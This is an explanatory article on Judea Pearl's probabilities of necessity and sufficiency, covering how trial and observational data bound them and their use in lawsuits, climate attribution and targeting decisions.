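# Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation: necessity, sufficiency, and their use in blame and in decisions

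## What the probabilities of causation measure, and why Pearl says blame needs counterfactuals

Probabilities of causation are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how likely it is that one event was necessary to produce another, sufficient to produce it, or both. They apply to single cases, such as whether a drug killed a particular patient or an aspirin cured this morning's headache. Courts often face such questions. In a civil suit for damages, the plaintiff should win if it is more probable than not that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's action. Applying that standard requires the probability of a claim about events that never took place, and ordinary statistics has no symbol for such events.

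The distinction between necessary and sufficient causes goes back to John Stuart Mill in 1843. In 1989, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "probability of causation" for cases of disease. In 1999, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined three such quantities in *Probabilities of causation* and derived each from equations that describe how events come about. In a sequel, *Probabilities of causation* (2000), Jin Tian and Pearl worked out how precisely data can determine these quantities. From 2019, Pearl, Ang Li and Scott Mueller applied them to decisions about whom to treat or target.

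Pearl also argues that neither statistics nor an experiment can, in general, establish by itself that one thing was to blame for another, because blame depends on what would have happened otherwise.

### The ladder of causation and structural models

Pearl ranks causal questions on three rungs, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest rung, association, concerns which things tend to occur together. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of customers who buy toothpaste being more likely to buy floss as well, which a shop can learn from its sales records alone. The middle rung, intervention, concerns what happens if someone acts. The shop can't tell from the same records what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises may have come when the market was different. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns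 what would have happened if something had been different, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" The patient has already taken the aspirin, and nobody can go back and withhold it. Information that answers questions on one rung can also answer questions on the rungs below it, but not on those above.

Pearl defines counterfactuals using a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives its variable's value in terms of other variables and background factors, and represents a mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the others. The background factors, written U, have unknown values, so the model also needs a probability P(u) for each possible setting u. In one of Pearl's examples, the season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery.

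Y_x is the value the outcome Y would take for a given individual if X were set to x. We find it by replacing the equation that normally produces X with X = x, leaving every other equation alone, and solving for Y. If the model has no feedback loops, each setting u gives a single value of Y_x. The probability that Y_x equals y is the total probability of all the settings that lead to y. Setting X differs from observing it. For example, someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry, but they would learn nothing about the season by turning it on themselves.

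Suppose the pavement is slippery and the sprinkler is on. Would the pavement have been slippery if the sprinkler had been off? Pearl answers in three steps, using a version of the model in which only the season is uncertain.

1. Abduction: update P(u) on the evidence. In this model a running sprinkler points to spring or summer, and so to no rain.
2. Action: delete the sprinkler's equation and set the sprinkler to off. The season stays as the evidence showed it.
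3. Prediction: recompute the outcome. With no rain and no sprinkler the pavement is dry, so the probability that it would have been slippery is 0.

A counterfactual differs from a forecast because it includes the update. A forecast of what happens when the sprinklers are off would average over all seasons, including rainy ones.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the four kinds of response

The probabilities of causation deal with events that either happen or do not. Write x and y when cause and outcome occur, x' and y' when they do not. Then y_x means that the outcome would occur with X present, and y'_{x'} that it would not occur with X absent. Pearl's three quantities are:

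- Probability of necessity, PN = P(y'_{x'} | x, y): given that cause and effect both occurred, the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause.
- Probability of sufficiency, PS = P(y_x | x', y'): given that neither occurred, the chance that the cause would have produced the effect.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'}): the chance that an individual has the outcome with the cause and lacks it without.

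Lawyers care most about PN, since in a lawsuit the exposure and the injury are usually fairly well established. PS is useful to a health official who wants to know what a hazard would do to healthy people who have not been exposed to it.

A person can respond to a yes-or-no cause in four ways. A complier has the outcome only with X, a defier has it only without X, an always-taker has it either way, and a never-taker never has it. These names come from research on who takes an assigned treatment, and they fit outcomes such as death poorly. PNS is the share of compliers in the population. People who had both X and the outcome are compliers or always-takers, and PN is the share of them who are compliers. People who had neither are compliers or never-takers, and PS is the share of them who are compliers.

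An identity links the three:

PNS = P(x, y)·PN + P(x', y')·PS

The equation counts compliers in the two groups on its right-hand side. Every complier falls into one of these groups, because compliers either had both X and the outcome or had neither. The proof relies on consistency, the property that if X in fact had the value x, then Y_x is the outcome that occurred.

Pearl's firing squad example shows how far PN and PS can diverge. A court orders an execution with probability 1/2. If it does, a captain signals and two perfect marksmen, A and B, both fire. Let X be A's shot and Y the prisoner's death. When A has fired and the prisoner is dead, the court must have ordered the execution, so B also fired and the prisoner would have died without A's shot. PN is therefore 0. When A has not fired and the prisoner is alive, there was no order, but a shot from A would have killed the prisoner, so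 PS is 1. Each situation has probability 1/2, so PNS = ½·0 + ½·1 = ½.

### Why an explanation needs both: the match and the oxygen

A fire breaks out after someone strikes a match in a room that contains oxygen. There would have been no fire without the match, and none without the oxygen, so both have a PN of 1. Yet people asked for the cause will name the match. Tian and Pearl note that if something else might have struck a spark, the oxygen even has a higher PN than the match.

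Sufficiency explains the preference. Suppose oxygen is present with probability p_o, close to 1, and a match is struck with probability p_m, close to 0, and the two are independent. The match's PS is the probability that striking it would start a fire, given that no match was struck and there was no fire. The missing fire gives no information about the oxygen, since without a match there would be no fire with or without oxygen. The match's PS is therefore p_o. By the same reasoning, the oxygen's PS is only p_m.

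PS on its own would mislead in other cases. Someone who fires at a person from 1,000 meters away will almost certainly miss, so the shot has a very low PS. If it hits, the shooter is plainly the culprit, and the shot has a high PN. Tian and Pearl conclude that a robot explaining a fire would have to consider both PN and PS.

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, returns to the fire example to show that experiments cannot determine PS either. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the match and the oxygen are both present or both absent. An experimenter who strikes matches at random will get a fire half the time. But any room with no match and no fire also has no oxygen, so striking a match there would not have started a fire, and PS is 0. If two independent coins decide instead, Pearl gives a PS of 1/3. That figure comes from updating only on the absence of fire, which gives a related quantity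 that Pearl named the probability of enablement in 1999. The definition of PS also requires updating on the absence of the match, which gives 1/2.

*The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl's popular book with Dana Mackenzie, explains why people name the match rather than the oxygen as the cause of a fire by what they can be expected to anticipate. Someone who lights a match should expect oxygen to be present, but nobody pumps the oxygen out of a house in case someone strikes a match. On this account, explaining an event is close to assigning responsibility for it.

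### Two drugs that no trial can tell apart

Pearl places attribution on the top rung, counterfactuals, without qualification. *The Seven Tools* describes counterfactuals as building blocks of legal and moral reasoning, and reads the lawyer's "but for" as a comparison between the real world and one in which the defendant did not act. *Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022) makes the same point against Philip Dawid, a Cambridge statistician who bases causal inference on decision theory. Dawid's framework compares the probabilities of outcomes under each available action, without using counterfactuals. Pearl grants that it is coherent for questions about interventions, but says it gives up "the entirety of Rung-3", which includes the probabilities of causation.

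Mueller and Pearl (2022) make the argument with an example in *Personalized Decision Making*. In a randomized trial, 10% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients die. The drug could affect nobody, or it could kill 10% of people and save a different 10%. With death as the outcome, the response types and values of PN are as follows.

| Response type | Drug affects nobody | Drug kills 10%, saves 10% |
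|---|---|---|
| Complier (dies only if treated) | 0% | 10% |
| Defier (dies only if untreated) | 0% | 10% |
| Always-taker (dies either way) | 10% | 0% |
| Never-taker (survives either way) | 90% | 80% |
| Deaths among the treated | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths among the untreated | 10% | 10% |
| PN for a treated person who died | 0 | 1 |

If the drug affects nobody, every treated patient who died would have died without it. If it kills 10% of people and saves another 10%, nobody would die both with and without it, so the drug caused every death in the treated group. A court that knew which model was true would find for the manufacturer in the first case and for the family in the second, but the trial cannot distinguish the two models, however many patients take part. The trial would also look the same if the drug killed any share k of people up to 10% and saved an equal share, in which case PN is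 k divided by 10%. Records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug can narrow the range of possible values for PN.

The drug trial is typical. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural model (all but a set of measure zero), knowing all the facts on one rung leaves questions on the next rung open, because some other model agrees on all those facts and differs higher up. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) identify the exceptions for a trial with a yes-or-no outcome. The trial fixes the shares of all four response types only if one of the two groups has an outcome rate of exactly 0% or 100%. For instance, if nobody in the untreated group had died, every death among the treated would be attributed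 to the drug. The theorem concerns what can be learned from data alone, and an investigator who also knows something about the mechanism can learn more.

### Whether joint counterfactuals mean anything

The table presupposes that each patient has two definite responses, one with the drug and one without. Dawid has long objected to this assumption. Nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, so Y_x and Y_{x'} never appear together in any record. Dawid and his fellow statistician Stephen Senn doubt that the pair really exists. They argue that it makes sense only in a universe whose present state determines its whole future, and that even there it is hard to allow for a doctor's free choice of treatment or for events after the treatment.

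Tian and Pearl reply that we don't need to observe the pair, because a structural model gives it a joint probability. They feed the same setting u of the background factors into two altered copies of the model, one with X = x and one with X = x', and each copy yields a definite outcome. The probability of any combination of outcomes is the sum of P(u) over the settings that produce it. On this view, the randomness in the data reflects our ignorance of each person's physiology, history and circumstances.

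That is a good answer to the charge that the joint probability is undefined, but it leaves open whether patients really have fixed responses. If they don't, formulas for the probability of causation can disagree widely. Suppose that each patient in the trial, treated or not, has a 10% chance of death, and that no fact about the patient determines the outcome in advance. Robins and Greenland's formula for chancy outcomes divides the excess risk under treatment by the risk under treatment, which gives 0. Tian and Pearl's suggested extension to intrinsic chance draws the untreated outcome independently of the treated one. It therefore gives 0.9, the chance of surviving without treatment, even though the drug changes nobody's risk. Pearl accepted in 1999 that the probabilities of causation have no unique value in such models.

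An appendix to the 1999 paper offers a different defense, which treats counterfactuals as compressed predictions. If someone bets heads on a fair coin and wins, "Had I bet tails, I would have lost" is in effect a prediction that tails would lose the next bet, provided the payoff rule and the position of the coin stay the same. Pearl admits that the sentence loses most of its predictive use if the coin is tossed again. It still carries information about how the bookmaker pays, which the winning rates alone do not, since a bookmaker who ignored the bets and paid out at random would produce the same rates. Pearl holds that a counterfactual has empirical content only if the background factors persist or could be discovered later. Many medical cases plausibly meet this condition. If the drug kills some patients because of a gene, researchers may one day find the gene, and the two models in the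 table would then predict different observations.

On blame, Dawid is closer to Pearl than their quarrel suggests. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, separate the question of what an intervention is likely to do from the question of whether an exposure caused the outcome in an individual case. Courts face the second question, and Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, write that some form of counterfactual reasoning "appears unavoidable" in answering it. They add that the answers are typically sensitive to arbitrary and untestable assumptions. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, set out to put limits on that probability for use in legal cases, which suggests that they consider it meaningful. The remaining disagreement about blame is therefore over how far to trust the answers.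 Dawid and Pearl disagree much more sharply on a separate question, whether counterfactuals should also guide the choice of treatment.

### Backup causes, knowledge and intent

PN fails to identify a cause when a second cause would have produced the effect anyway. In the firing squad, PN is 0 for A's shot and, by symmetry, for B's, so neither marksman counts as a necessary cause of a death they both caused. PS is 1 for both shots, which helps here but not always. For example, a lamp might be wired so that either of two switches can light it, but turning on switch 1 disconnects switch 2. When both are on, current flows only through switch 1, and most people would call that switch the cause. PN and PS cannot distinguish the two switches, because they depend only on which settings light the lamp, not on the wiring.

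Pearl also works through a murder puzzle from the philosopher Patrick Suppes. One enemy poisons a desert traveler's canteen, and another, unaware of the poison, shoots the canteen empty. The traveler dies. Either act alone would have killed the traveler, so PN is 0 for both enemies. But if a post-mortem finds dehydration and no cyanide, Pearl attributes the death to the shot, using a version of PS for single events that takes into account evidence about how the death came about.

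Tian and Pearl therefore call PN and PS too crude for processes with several stages. Joseph Halpern and Pearl addressed this problem in their work on "actual causation", which includes the intermediate steps in the definition of a cause. An early version of the idea appears in the 1999 paper. An event is an actual cause if the outcome would not have happened without it in a slightly altered model, such as a circuit in which the other switch has no power. This test is still counterfactual, so backup causes show a weakness in PN as a measure of blame but don't refute Pearl's claim that blame needs counterfactuals.

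Causation is also only part of moral blame. The probability theorist Glenn Shafer (2000) writes that attribution of responsibility always rests on a claim about causation. It usually also depends on other things, above all what the person knew and intended. A doctor who prescribed the drug from the table after reading only the trial may have caused a death with a PN of 1 and done nothing wrong, because the doctor could not have learned of the danger from the trial. PN does not measure the doctor's state of mind. PS comes a little nearer, since it measures what an act could be expected to bring about. Pearl thinks the law should give PS some weight for that reason, but he leaves it to others to decide how much.

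### What Pearl concludes for machines

In *The Seven Tools*, Pearl uses the ladder to argue that artificial intelligence systems which learn only associations cannot reason about new actions or explain why something happened, however much data they have. An abstract for one of his talks goes further and says that such systems cannot be the basis for human-level intelligence. Learning by trial and error does not solve this problem. Even if a program has found that one action tends to earn a reward and another tends not to, it cannot conclude from this, after a particular failure, that the other action would have succeeded. Pearl exempts prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where counterfactuals matter less.

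The argument is strongest as a claim about data. It is weaker when applied to a language model, because the model's training text includes descriptions of mechanisms, reports of experiments and many human judgments about what would have happened otherwise. Once a program has the equations and the probabilities of the background factors, the three steps are ordinary computation, and Pearl presents them as an algorithm. A program given the bookmaker's payout rules could calculate the PN of a winning bet as well as any person, but neither could determine whether the drug killed the patient from only the death rates in Mueller and Pearl's trial.

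## How data limit the probability that one event caused another

The death rates from a trial could not show whether the drug in Mueller and Pearl's example killed a particular patient. Records of people who chose for themselves whether to take a drug add information, and in 2000 Tian and Pearl worked out how much the two kinds of data reveal together. The result is usually an interval for PN, PS or PNS. Their intervals are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval follows from the same data and assumptions, because for every value inside the interval, some structural model fits the data and yields that value.

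### Eight unknowns and a linear program

There are four response types, and each person either received X or did not, so everyone falls into one of eight groups. Tian and Pearl treat the sizes of these groups as unknowns. Write C, D, A and N for the population shares of compliers, defiers, always-takers and never-takers, with a subscript 1 for people who received X and 0 for people who did not. Observational data, the joint frequencies of X and Y when people choose for themselves, give four equations:

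- A₁ + C₁ = P(x, y)
- D₁ + N₁ = P(x, y')
- A₀ + D₀ = P(x', y)
- C₀ + N₀ = P(x', y')

Experimental data, the outcome rates under random assignment, give two more:

- A₁ + C₁ + A₀ + C₀ = P(y_x)
- A₁ + D₁ + A₀ + D₀ = P(y_{x'})

No share can be negative. Six equations cannot fix eight unknowns, so many different populations usually fit the same data. In this notation PN is C₁/P(x, y), PS is C₀/P(x', y'), and PNS is C₁ + C₀. Finding the smallest and largest value of such a quantity under linear constraints is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve routinely. Tian and Pearl used software by Alexander Balke that returns general formulas instead of numbers:

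- max{0, [P(y) − P(y_{x'})] / P(x, y)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(y'_{x'}) − P(x', y')] / P(x, y)}
- max{0, [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y')} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, [P(y_x) − P(x, y)] / P(x', y')}
- PNS is at least the largest of 0, P(y_x) − P(y), P(y) − P(y_{x'}) and the sum of those two differences. It is at most the smallest of P(y_x), 1 − P(y_{x'}), P(x, y) + P(x', y'), and the trial's difference P(y_x) − P(y_{x'}) plus the observed shares P(x, y') and P(x', y).

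The bounds on PN are easy to derive by hand. Subtracting A₀ + D₀ = P(x', y) from the last experimental equation leaves A₁ + D₁ = P(y_{x'}) − P(x', y). This is the share of the population that received X and would have had the outcome without it. Since A₁ = P(x, y) − C₁, substituting and rearranging gives

C₁ = P(y) − P(y_{x'}) + D₁

The only unknown on the right is D₁, the share of people who are defiers and received X. Setting D₁ to its minimum, 0, and dividing by P(x, y) gives the lower bound on PN. D₁ is at most P(x, y'), because defiers who received X did not have the outcome. Using this maximum instead gives the upper bound.

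Without further assumptions, neither trial data nor records of free choices alone can limit the probability of necessity (PN). Trial data don't show how the people who would choose X differ from everyone else, and records of free choices don't show what would have happened to those people without X.

### The lawsuit over Mr. A's death

Tian and Pearl illustrate the bounds with an invented lawsuit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the plaintiff blames the manufacturer. The manufacturer cites a trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The plaintiff answers that the trial describes all patients, while Mr. A chose to take the drug and died. The plaintiff then produces records of people who chose for themselves whether to take it. Half of them took the drug, and 2 per 1,000 of those died, compared with 28 per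 1,000 of those who did not take it.

Together, the trial and the records show that the drug certainly killed Mr. A. They give P(y) = 0.015, P(y_{x'}) = 0.014 and P(x, y) = 0.001, so the lower bound on PN is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. The case looks weak from either source alone. The trial's excess risk gives (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016 = 0.125, far below the one half that a civil court requires. The records seem to favor the manufacturer even more, since users of the drug died much less often than non-users.

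An example with 2,000 people, half of whom chose the drug, shows why. According to the trial, 14 per 1,000, or 28 people in all, would die without the drug. Among the 1,000 who declined it, 28 died, and they account for everyone who would die without it. None of the 1,000 users would therefore have died without the drug, so it must have caused the two deaths among them. The records hid this harm because the terminal patients all avoided the drug. The manufacturer had warned of the opposite bias, that such patients might be especially inclined to take it.

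The following populations are the only ones that fit both data sets. The number a can be anything from 0 to 28.

| Response type | 1,000 who chose the drug | 1,000 who declined it |
|---|---|---|
| Complier (dies only with the drug) | 2 | 30 − a |
| Defier (dies only without it) | 0 | 28 − a |
| Always-taker (dies either way) | 0 | a |
| Never-taker (survives either way) | 998 | 942 + a |

All the uncertainty is about people who declined the drug. PS is (30 − a)/972, so a non-user who survived would have had a 0.2% to 3.1% chance of dying if they had taken it. PNS is between 0.002 and 0.016.

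### How fragile the result is

Suppose 15 per 1,000 had died without the drug in the trial instead of 14. Then 30 of the 2,000 people would die without it. The non-users who died account for 28 of these, so the other two must be users. If they are the two users who died, the drug killed neither of them. If they are two users who survived, the drug saved them and killed both of those who died. The lower bound on PN falls from 1 to 0 while the upper bound stays at 1, so the data no longer limit PN.

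With 13 deaths per 1,000, only 26 of the 2,000 people would die without the drug, but 28 non-users died. No single population could produce both numbers. Unless sampling error explains the mismatch, the trial and the records must come from different populations, although the method assumes that they come from the same one.

Tian and Pearl call the numbers "obviously contrived". The example proves that data can sometimes settle whether a drug caused a death without any assumption about how the drug works, but it gives no reason to expect this often. In a real trial with 1,000 untreated patients, chance would typically move the count of 14 deaths by about four in either direction.

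Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* that a trial of 1,921 people and an observational study of the same size are enough to estimate the PNS bounds with a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. An earlier rule by Li, Mao and Pearl (2022) required 6,147 people in each because it added up the largest possible errors of the separate frequencies, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

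Neither figure helps much for rare outcomes. In Mr. A's case, a margin of 0.05 is wider than the range of PNS. The bounds on PN also involve dividing by P(x, y), which is 0.001 here, so every error grows a thousandfold. Estimating the lower bound on PN to within 0.1 would take more than 5 million untreated patients in the trial, even if the observational frequencies were known exactly.

### What exogeneity and monotonicity add

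Investigators who lack such data can still reach an exact value if they make assumptions. One is exogeneity, or no confounding, which means that those who received X would have responded to it as everyone else would. In symbols, P(y_x) = P(y | x) and P(y_{x'}) = P(y | x'). Random assignment guarantees this for the participants in a trial. Under exogeneity the lower bound on PN becomes 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio P(y | x)/P(y | x'). Epidemiologists call this bound the excess risk ratio and often read it as the probability of causation itself. The upper bound is usually 1.

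Monotonicity is the assumption that X never prevents the outcome in anyone, so there are no defiers. D₁ is then 0, and the equation from the hand derivation gives PN exactly:

PN = [P(y) − P(y_{x'})] / P(x, y) = 1 − 1/RR + [P(y | x') − P(y_{x'})] / P(x, y)

The last term corrects for confounding. Under exogeneity it is 0, so with both assumptions PN is exactly 1 − 1/RR. Without exogeneity the correction can be very large. In the records from Mr. A's lawsuit, the risk ratio is 2/28, so 1 − 1/RR is −13, which cannot be a probability. The correction is (0.028 − 0.014)/0.001 = 14, and the sum is 1, as before.

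Under the two assumptions, familiar statistics also give the exact values of the other probabilities. PNS equals the difference between the two outcome rates. PS equals that difference divided by 1 − P(y | x'). The psychologist Patricia Cheng had proposed this formula for PS as a measure of how strong people judge a cause to be.

Data can refute either assumption but cannot prove monotonicity. The lawsuit's data refute exogeneity, since 2 per 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 16 per 1,000 of those who were randomly assigned it. Monotonicity requires that P(y_{x'}) ≤ P(y) ≤ P(y_x). The lawsuit's figures of 14, 15 and 16 per 1,000 satisfy this condition, but they are also consistent with populations that violate monotonicity, in which the drug would have saved up to 28 of the people who declined it.

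### The "risk ratio above 2" rule

American courts have often held a defendant responsible when the exposure more than doubled the risk. The threshold follows from the formula 1 − 1/RR, which exceeds one half exactly when RR exceeds 2. Tian and Pearl call the rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not". If there is no confounding, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees that PN is above one half, even without monotonicity, the assumption that the exposure never prevents the injury. A risk ratio below 2 does not show that PN is below one half unless monotonicity holds. In Mueller and Pearl's trial the risk ratio was 1, yet the drug might have caused every death in the treated group. A court that rejects every claim with a risk ratio under 2 is therefore in effect assuming monotonicity.

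The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark raised a different objection in a 1999 paper on a swine flu vaccine. According to Tian and Pearl, they argued that epidemiological evidence may not prove causation in a specific case because it cannot account for all the plaintiff's characteristics. They implied that the right probability is the one for people who share those characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that, taken to the extreme, this demand would make every PN either 0 or 1, because in Tian and Pearl's models a complete description of a person determines the outcome. They believe that lawmakers, by writing "more probable than not", told courts to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist and to ignore features for which there are no data. Unlike a population average, PN is already conditional on the plaintiff's exposure and injury.

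This is a reasonable account of the legal standard, but experts can still disagree about which features to use. Suppose that an exposure multiplies the risk by 2.5 in the whole population and by 1.5 among people of the plaintiff's age. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, PN is 0.6 for the whole population and 0.33 for the age group. Tian and Pearl's answer implies using 0.33 if the data behind it are reliable, so the verdict may depend on how large an age group must be for its data to count as reliable.

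### Extreme weather

Climate scientists use the same formula to decide whether human activity caused a heatwave or a flood. They run many simulations with a given influence, such as greenhouse gas emissions, and many without it. If the event occurs with probability p₁ in the first set and p₀ in the second, the "fraction of attributable risk" is 1 − p₀/p₁. In a 2004 study of the 2003 European heatwave, Peter Stott and colleagues concluded that human influence was very likely responsible for over half the risk of European summers more than 1.6°C above normal, which means a risk ratio (p₁/p₀) above 2, the threshold courts use.

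In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) connected this practice to the probabilities of causation. Exogeneity holds because researchers set the emissions in the simulations. Monotonicity, the assumption that emissions never prevent a heatwave, is harder to defend for a single event. Weather is chaotic, so removing emissions would change which summers turn out hot and might allow a few heatwaves that emissions had prevented. It is therefore safer to treat the fraction of attributable risk as a lower bound on PN than as its exact value.

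PN and PS can differ greatly for rare events. Suppose a heatwave has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 without emissions and 1 in 100 with them. Under both assumptions, PN is 0.9, but PS is only about 0.009, because most summers have no such heatwave even with emissions. Hannart and colleagues think PS matters more than PN in policy, where officials want to know whether a measure will be enough to achieve its goal.

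They also hope that a definition of cause will help answer the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth's objection that every weather event has many causes, so none can be blamed. Under PN, several factors can each be necessary for the same event, as the match and the oxygen are for a fire. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) extends these measures from single events to changes in the climate, and *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) uses them for extremes that involve several locations at once.

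### More than two treatments or outcomes

Many decisions involve several options and several results. With n treatments and n outcomes there are nⁿ response types, and the linear program needs nⁿ·n unknowns, which is 8 when n is 2, 81 when n is 3 and 100 billion when n is 10. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2024) gives formulas for bounds that avoid the program. The bounds are sharp for questions about one hypothetical treatment, such as whether radiation would have cured a patient whom surgery did not. For questions about several treatments at once, the formulas build each bound from the bounds for fewer treatments. These bounds are valid but not always sharp, because the extreme cases used at different steps may be incompatible.

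In an example from Li and Pearl, an elderly cancer patient wants to know the probability that surgery would kill them, chemotherapy would change nothing and radiation would cure them. In an invented trial, each of these results has a probability above 60%, but the bounds on the probability of all three together are 0 and 9.9%. The upper bound comes from 900 patients who chose their own treatment. Anyone with this combination of responses must have had the matching result for the treatment they chose, and only 89 of the 900 did. The low joint probability shows only that few patients respond in exactly this way to all three treatments. It does not justify Li and Pearl's conclusion that the patient should not consider radiation, which had a higher cure rate (63%) and a lower death rate (8%) in the trial than either alternative.

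Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, replaced the step-by-step bounds with direct formulas. Consider a question that names one outcome for each of k treatments. For treatment j, let α_j be the share of people who have the named outcome in the trial, c_j the share who choose j for themselves, and β_j the share who choose it and have the named outcome. Then s_j = (1 − α_j) − (c_j − β_j) is the share who choose something else and would not have the named outcome under j. The probability that someone fits the whole description is at least the largest of

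- 0
- α₁ + … + α_k − (k − 1)
- β_i minus the sum of s_j over the other treatments, for any i

It is at most the smallest of

- the sum of all β_j, plus the share who choose a treatment that the question does not mention
- any single α_j
- the sum of α_j − β_j over any group of m ≥ 2 treatments, divided by m − 1

The sum is divided by m − 1 because a person who fits the description chose at most one treatment in the group and is therefore counted at least m − 1 times.

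In an example with three soft drinks, the new bounds are narrower than Li and Pearl's. A company wants to know how many customers would pay for a peach drink, ignore a melon drink and put a durian drink in their cart without paying. In the observational data, 53.7% of customers chose the durian drink and left it in the cart. The trial implies that 23% of customers would not pay for the peach drink. Customers who chose it and did not pay make up 22.1%, which leaves 0.9% among customers who did not choose it. The same calculation leaves 1.9% who did not choose the melon drink but would not ignore it. At least 53.7 − 0.9 − 1.9 = 50.9% of customers would therefore respond in all three ways, so the company learns that this group is a majority. Li and Pearl's method gives the same upper bound, 58.8%, but a lower bound of only 42.8%.

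Shu and colleagues had used the linear program to check that their bounds are sharp for three and four values. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, then proved that the bounds are sharp for any number of values. They first cut the program to at most 2ᵏ·n unknowns for questions of this form, since it only matters which of the k named outcomes a person would have and which treatment they chose. They then construct a population that attains the upper bound. To find the lower bound, they treat the problem as moving people through a network so that as few as possible fit the whole description. A classic theorem about flows in networks gives the minimum as the largest of 2ᵏ expressions, of which only k + 2 matter. A single formula also covers questions that, like PN, depend on which treatment a person received and what happened to them.

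### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Weight, blood pressure and financial loss have no natural division into "occurred" and "did not occur". *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines necessity with two thresholds. It is the probability that someone who received X and had an outcome of at least c₁ would have had an outcome below c₀ without X. Exogeneity and monotonicity determine this probability exactly only if the thresholds are equal. If c₁ is higher, the probability also depends on how much X raises the outcome, and monotonicity guarantees only that X never lowers it.

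One analysis of 4,642 births in Pennsylvania treated not smoking as the cause. For non-smoking mothers whose babies weighed at least 3,000 grams, it bounded the average probability that the baby would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if the mother had smoked. Assuming no confounding beyond measured characteristics such as age, education and prenatal visits, this probability lies between 0.063 and 0.143. Assuming monotonicity as well lowers the upper bound to 0.088. For mothers who did not drink alcohol, the corresponding intervals are 0.015 to 0.045 without monotonicity and 0.015 to 0.024 with it.

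Some researchers may doubt monotonicity, which here means that a mother's smoking never increases her baby's weight. Chaoge and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, that babies who would be heavier than others if their mothers smoked would also tend to be heavier if their mothers did not. Combined with a standard statistical model of how the two weights vary together, this assumption gives an interval of 0.063 to 0.097 for smoking, almost as narrow as the one under monotonicity. All these figures still depend on the absence of unmeasured confounding, which the study could not check without a trial.

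## Choosing whom to target: Li and Pearl's unit selection

A company deciding which customers should get a discount faces, in advance, the same uncertainty a court faces when it asks what caused an injury. The discount pays off with customers who would renew their contract only if they got it, is wasted on those who would renew anyway, and may drive some away. In *Unit Selection Based on Counterfactual Logic*, Li and Pearl (2019) define the unit selection problem as finding the people who would act as wanted if encouraged and not otherwise.

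Companies usually run a randomized trial (an A/B test) and target the groups in which the offer raises renewals most. Li and Pearl argue that this often selects the wrong people, and that their criterion, which combines trial data with observational data, does better.

### The benefit function

Let X be the offer and Y the renewal. The company decides what it gains or loses by selecting one person of each response type: β for a complier, γ for an always-taker, θ for a never-taker and δ for a defier. Defiers are less strange here than they sound. Li and Pearl suggest that a discount might remind some customers that they are paying for a service they no longer want. The benefit function is the average payoff from selecting a group of people who share certain characteristics:

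f = β·P(complier) + γ·P(always-taker) + θ·P(never-taker) + δ·P(defier)

The share of compliers is PNS. Once we know PNS, a trial gives the other three shares:

- always-takers: P(y_x) − PNS
- never-takers: P(y'_{x'}) − PNS
- defiers: P(y_{x'}) − P(y_x) + PNS

Substituting these into the benefit function gives

f = (γ − δ)P(y_x) + δP(y_{x'}) + θP(y'_{x'}) + σ·PNS, where σ = β − γ − θ + δ

A trial measures everything in f except the last term. Tian and Pearl's bounds on PNS therefore give bounds on f, and the interval for f is |σ| times as wide as the interval for PNS. Li and Pearl score each group by the midpoint of its interval. This minimizes the largest possible error, but the data do not make the midpoint more likely than other values in the interval.

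### When a randomized trial is enough

A trial gives f exactly in two cases. One is monotonicity, since the absence of defiers fixes PNS. The other is σ = 0, or β + δ = γ + θ, which Li and Pearl call gain equality. The formula is the same in both cases:

f = (β − θ)P(y_x) + (γ − β)P(y_{x'}) + θ

Call the right-hand side the trial score. If neither condition holds, f equals the trial score plus σ times the share of defiers.

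Li and Pearl illustrate gain equality with a search engine company deciding whether to recommend an advertisement. The payoffs, in units of user satisfaction, are 2 for compliers, 1 for always-takers, −1 for never-takers and −2 for defiers, so σ is 0. In an invented trial, 40% of users click with the recommendation and 50% without it. The trial score is 3·0.4 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3, so the company should not recommend the advertisement. It can conclude this without knowing how many users are of each type.

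Gain equality holds whenever the company cares only about what actually happens. Each payoff is then the value of what a customer does with the offer minus the value of what the customer does without it. A complier and a defier together produce one renewal and one departure, with or without the offer. So do an always-taker and a never-taker, so the two pairs have the same total payoff. For example, if a renewal is worth H and the discount costs D, the payoffs are H − D for a complier, −D for an always-taker, 0 for a never-taker and −H for a defier, and σ is 0. Gain equality also holds for a rule that selects a group if the offer helps more people than it harms. As *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) points out, this rule coincides with the ordinary one based on average outcomes.

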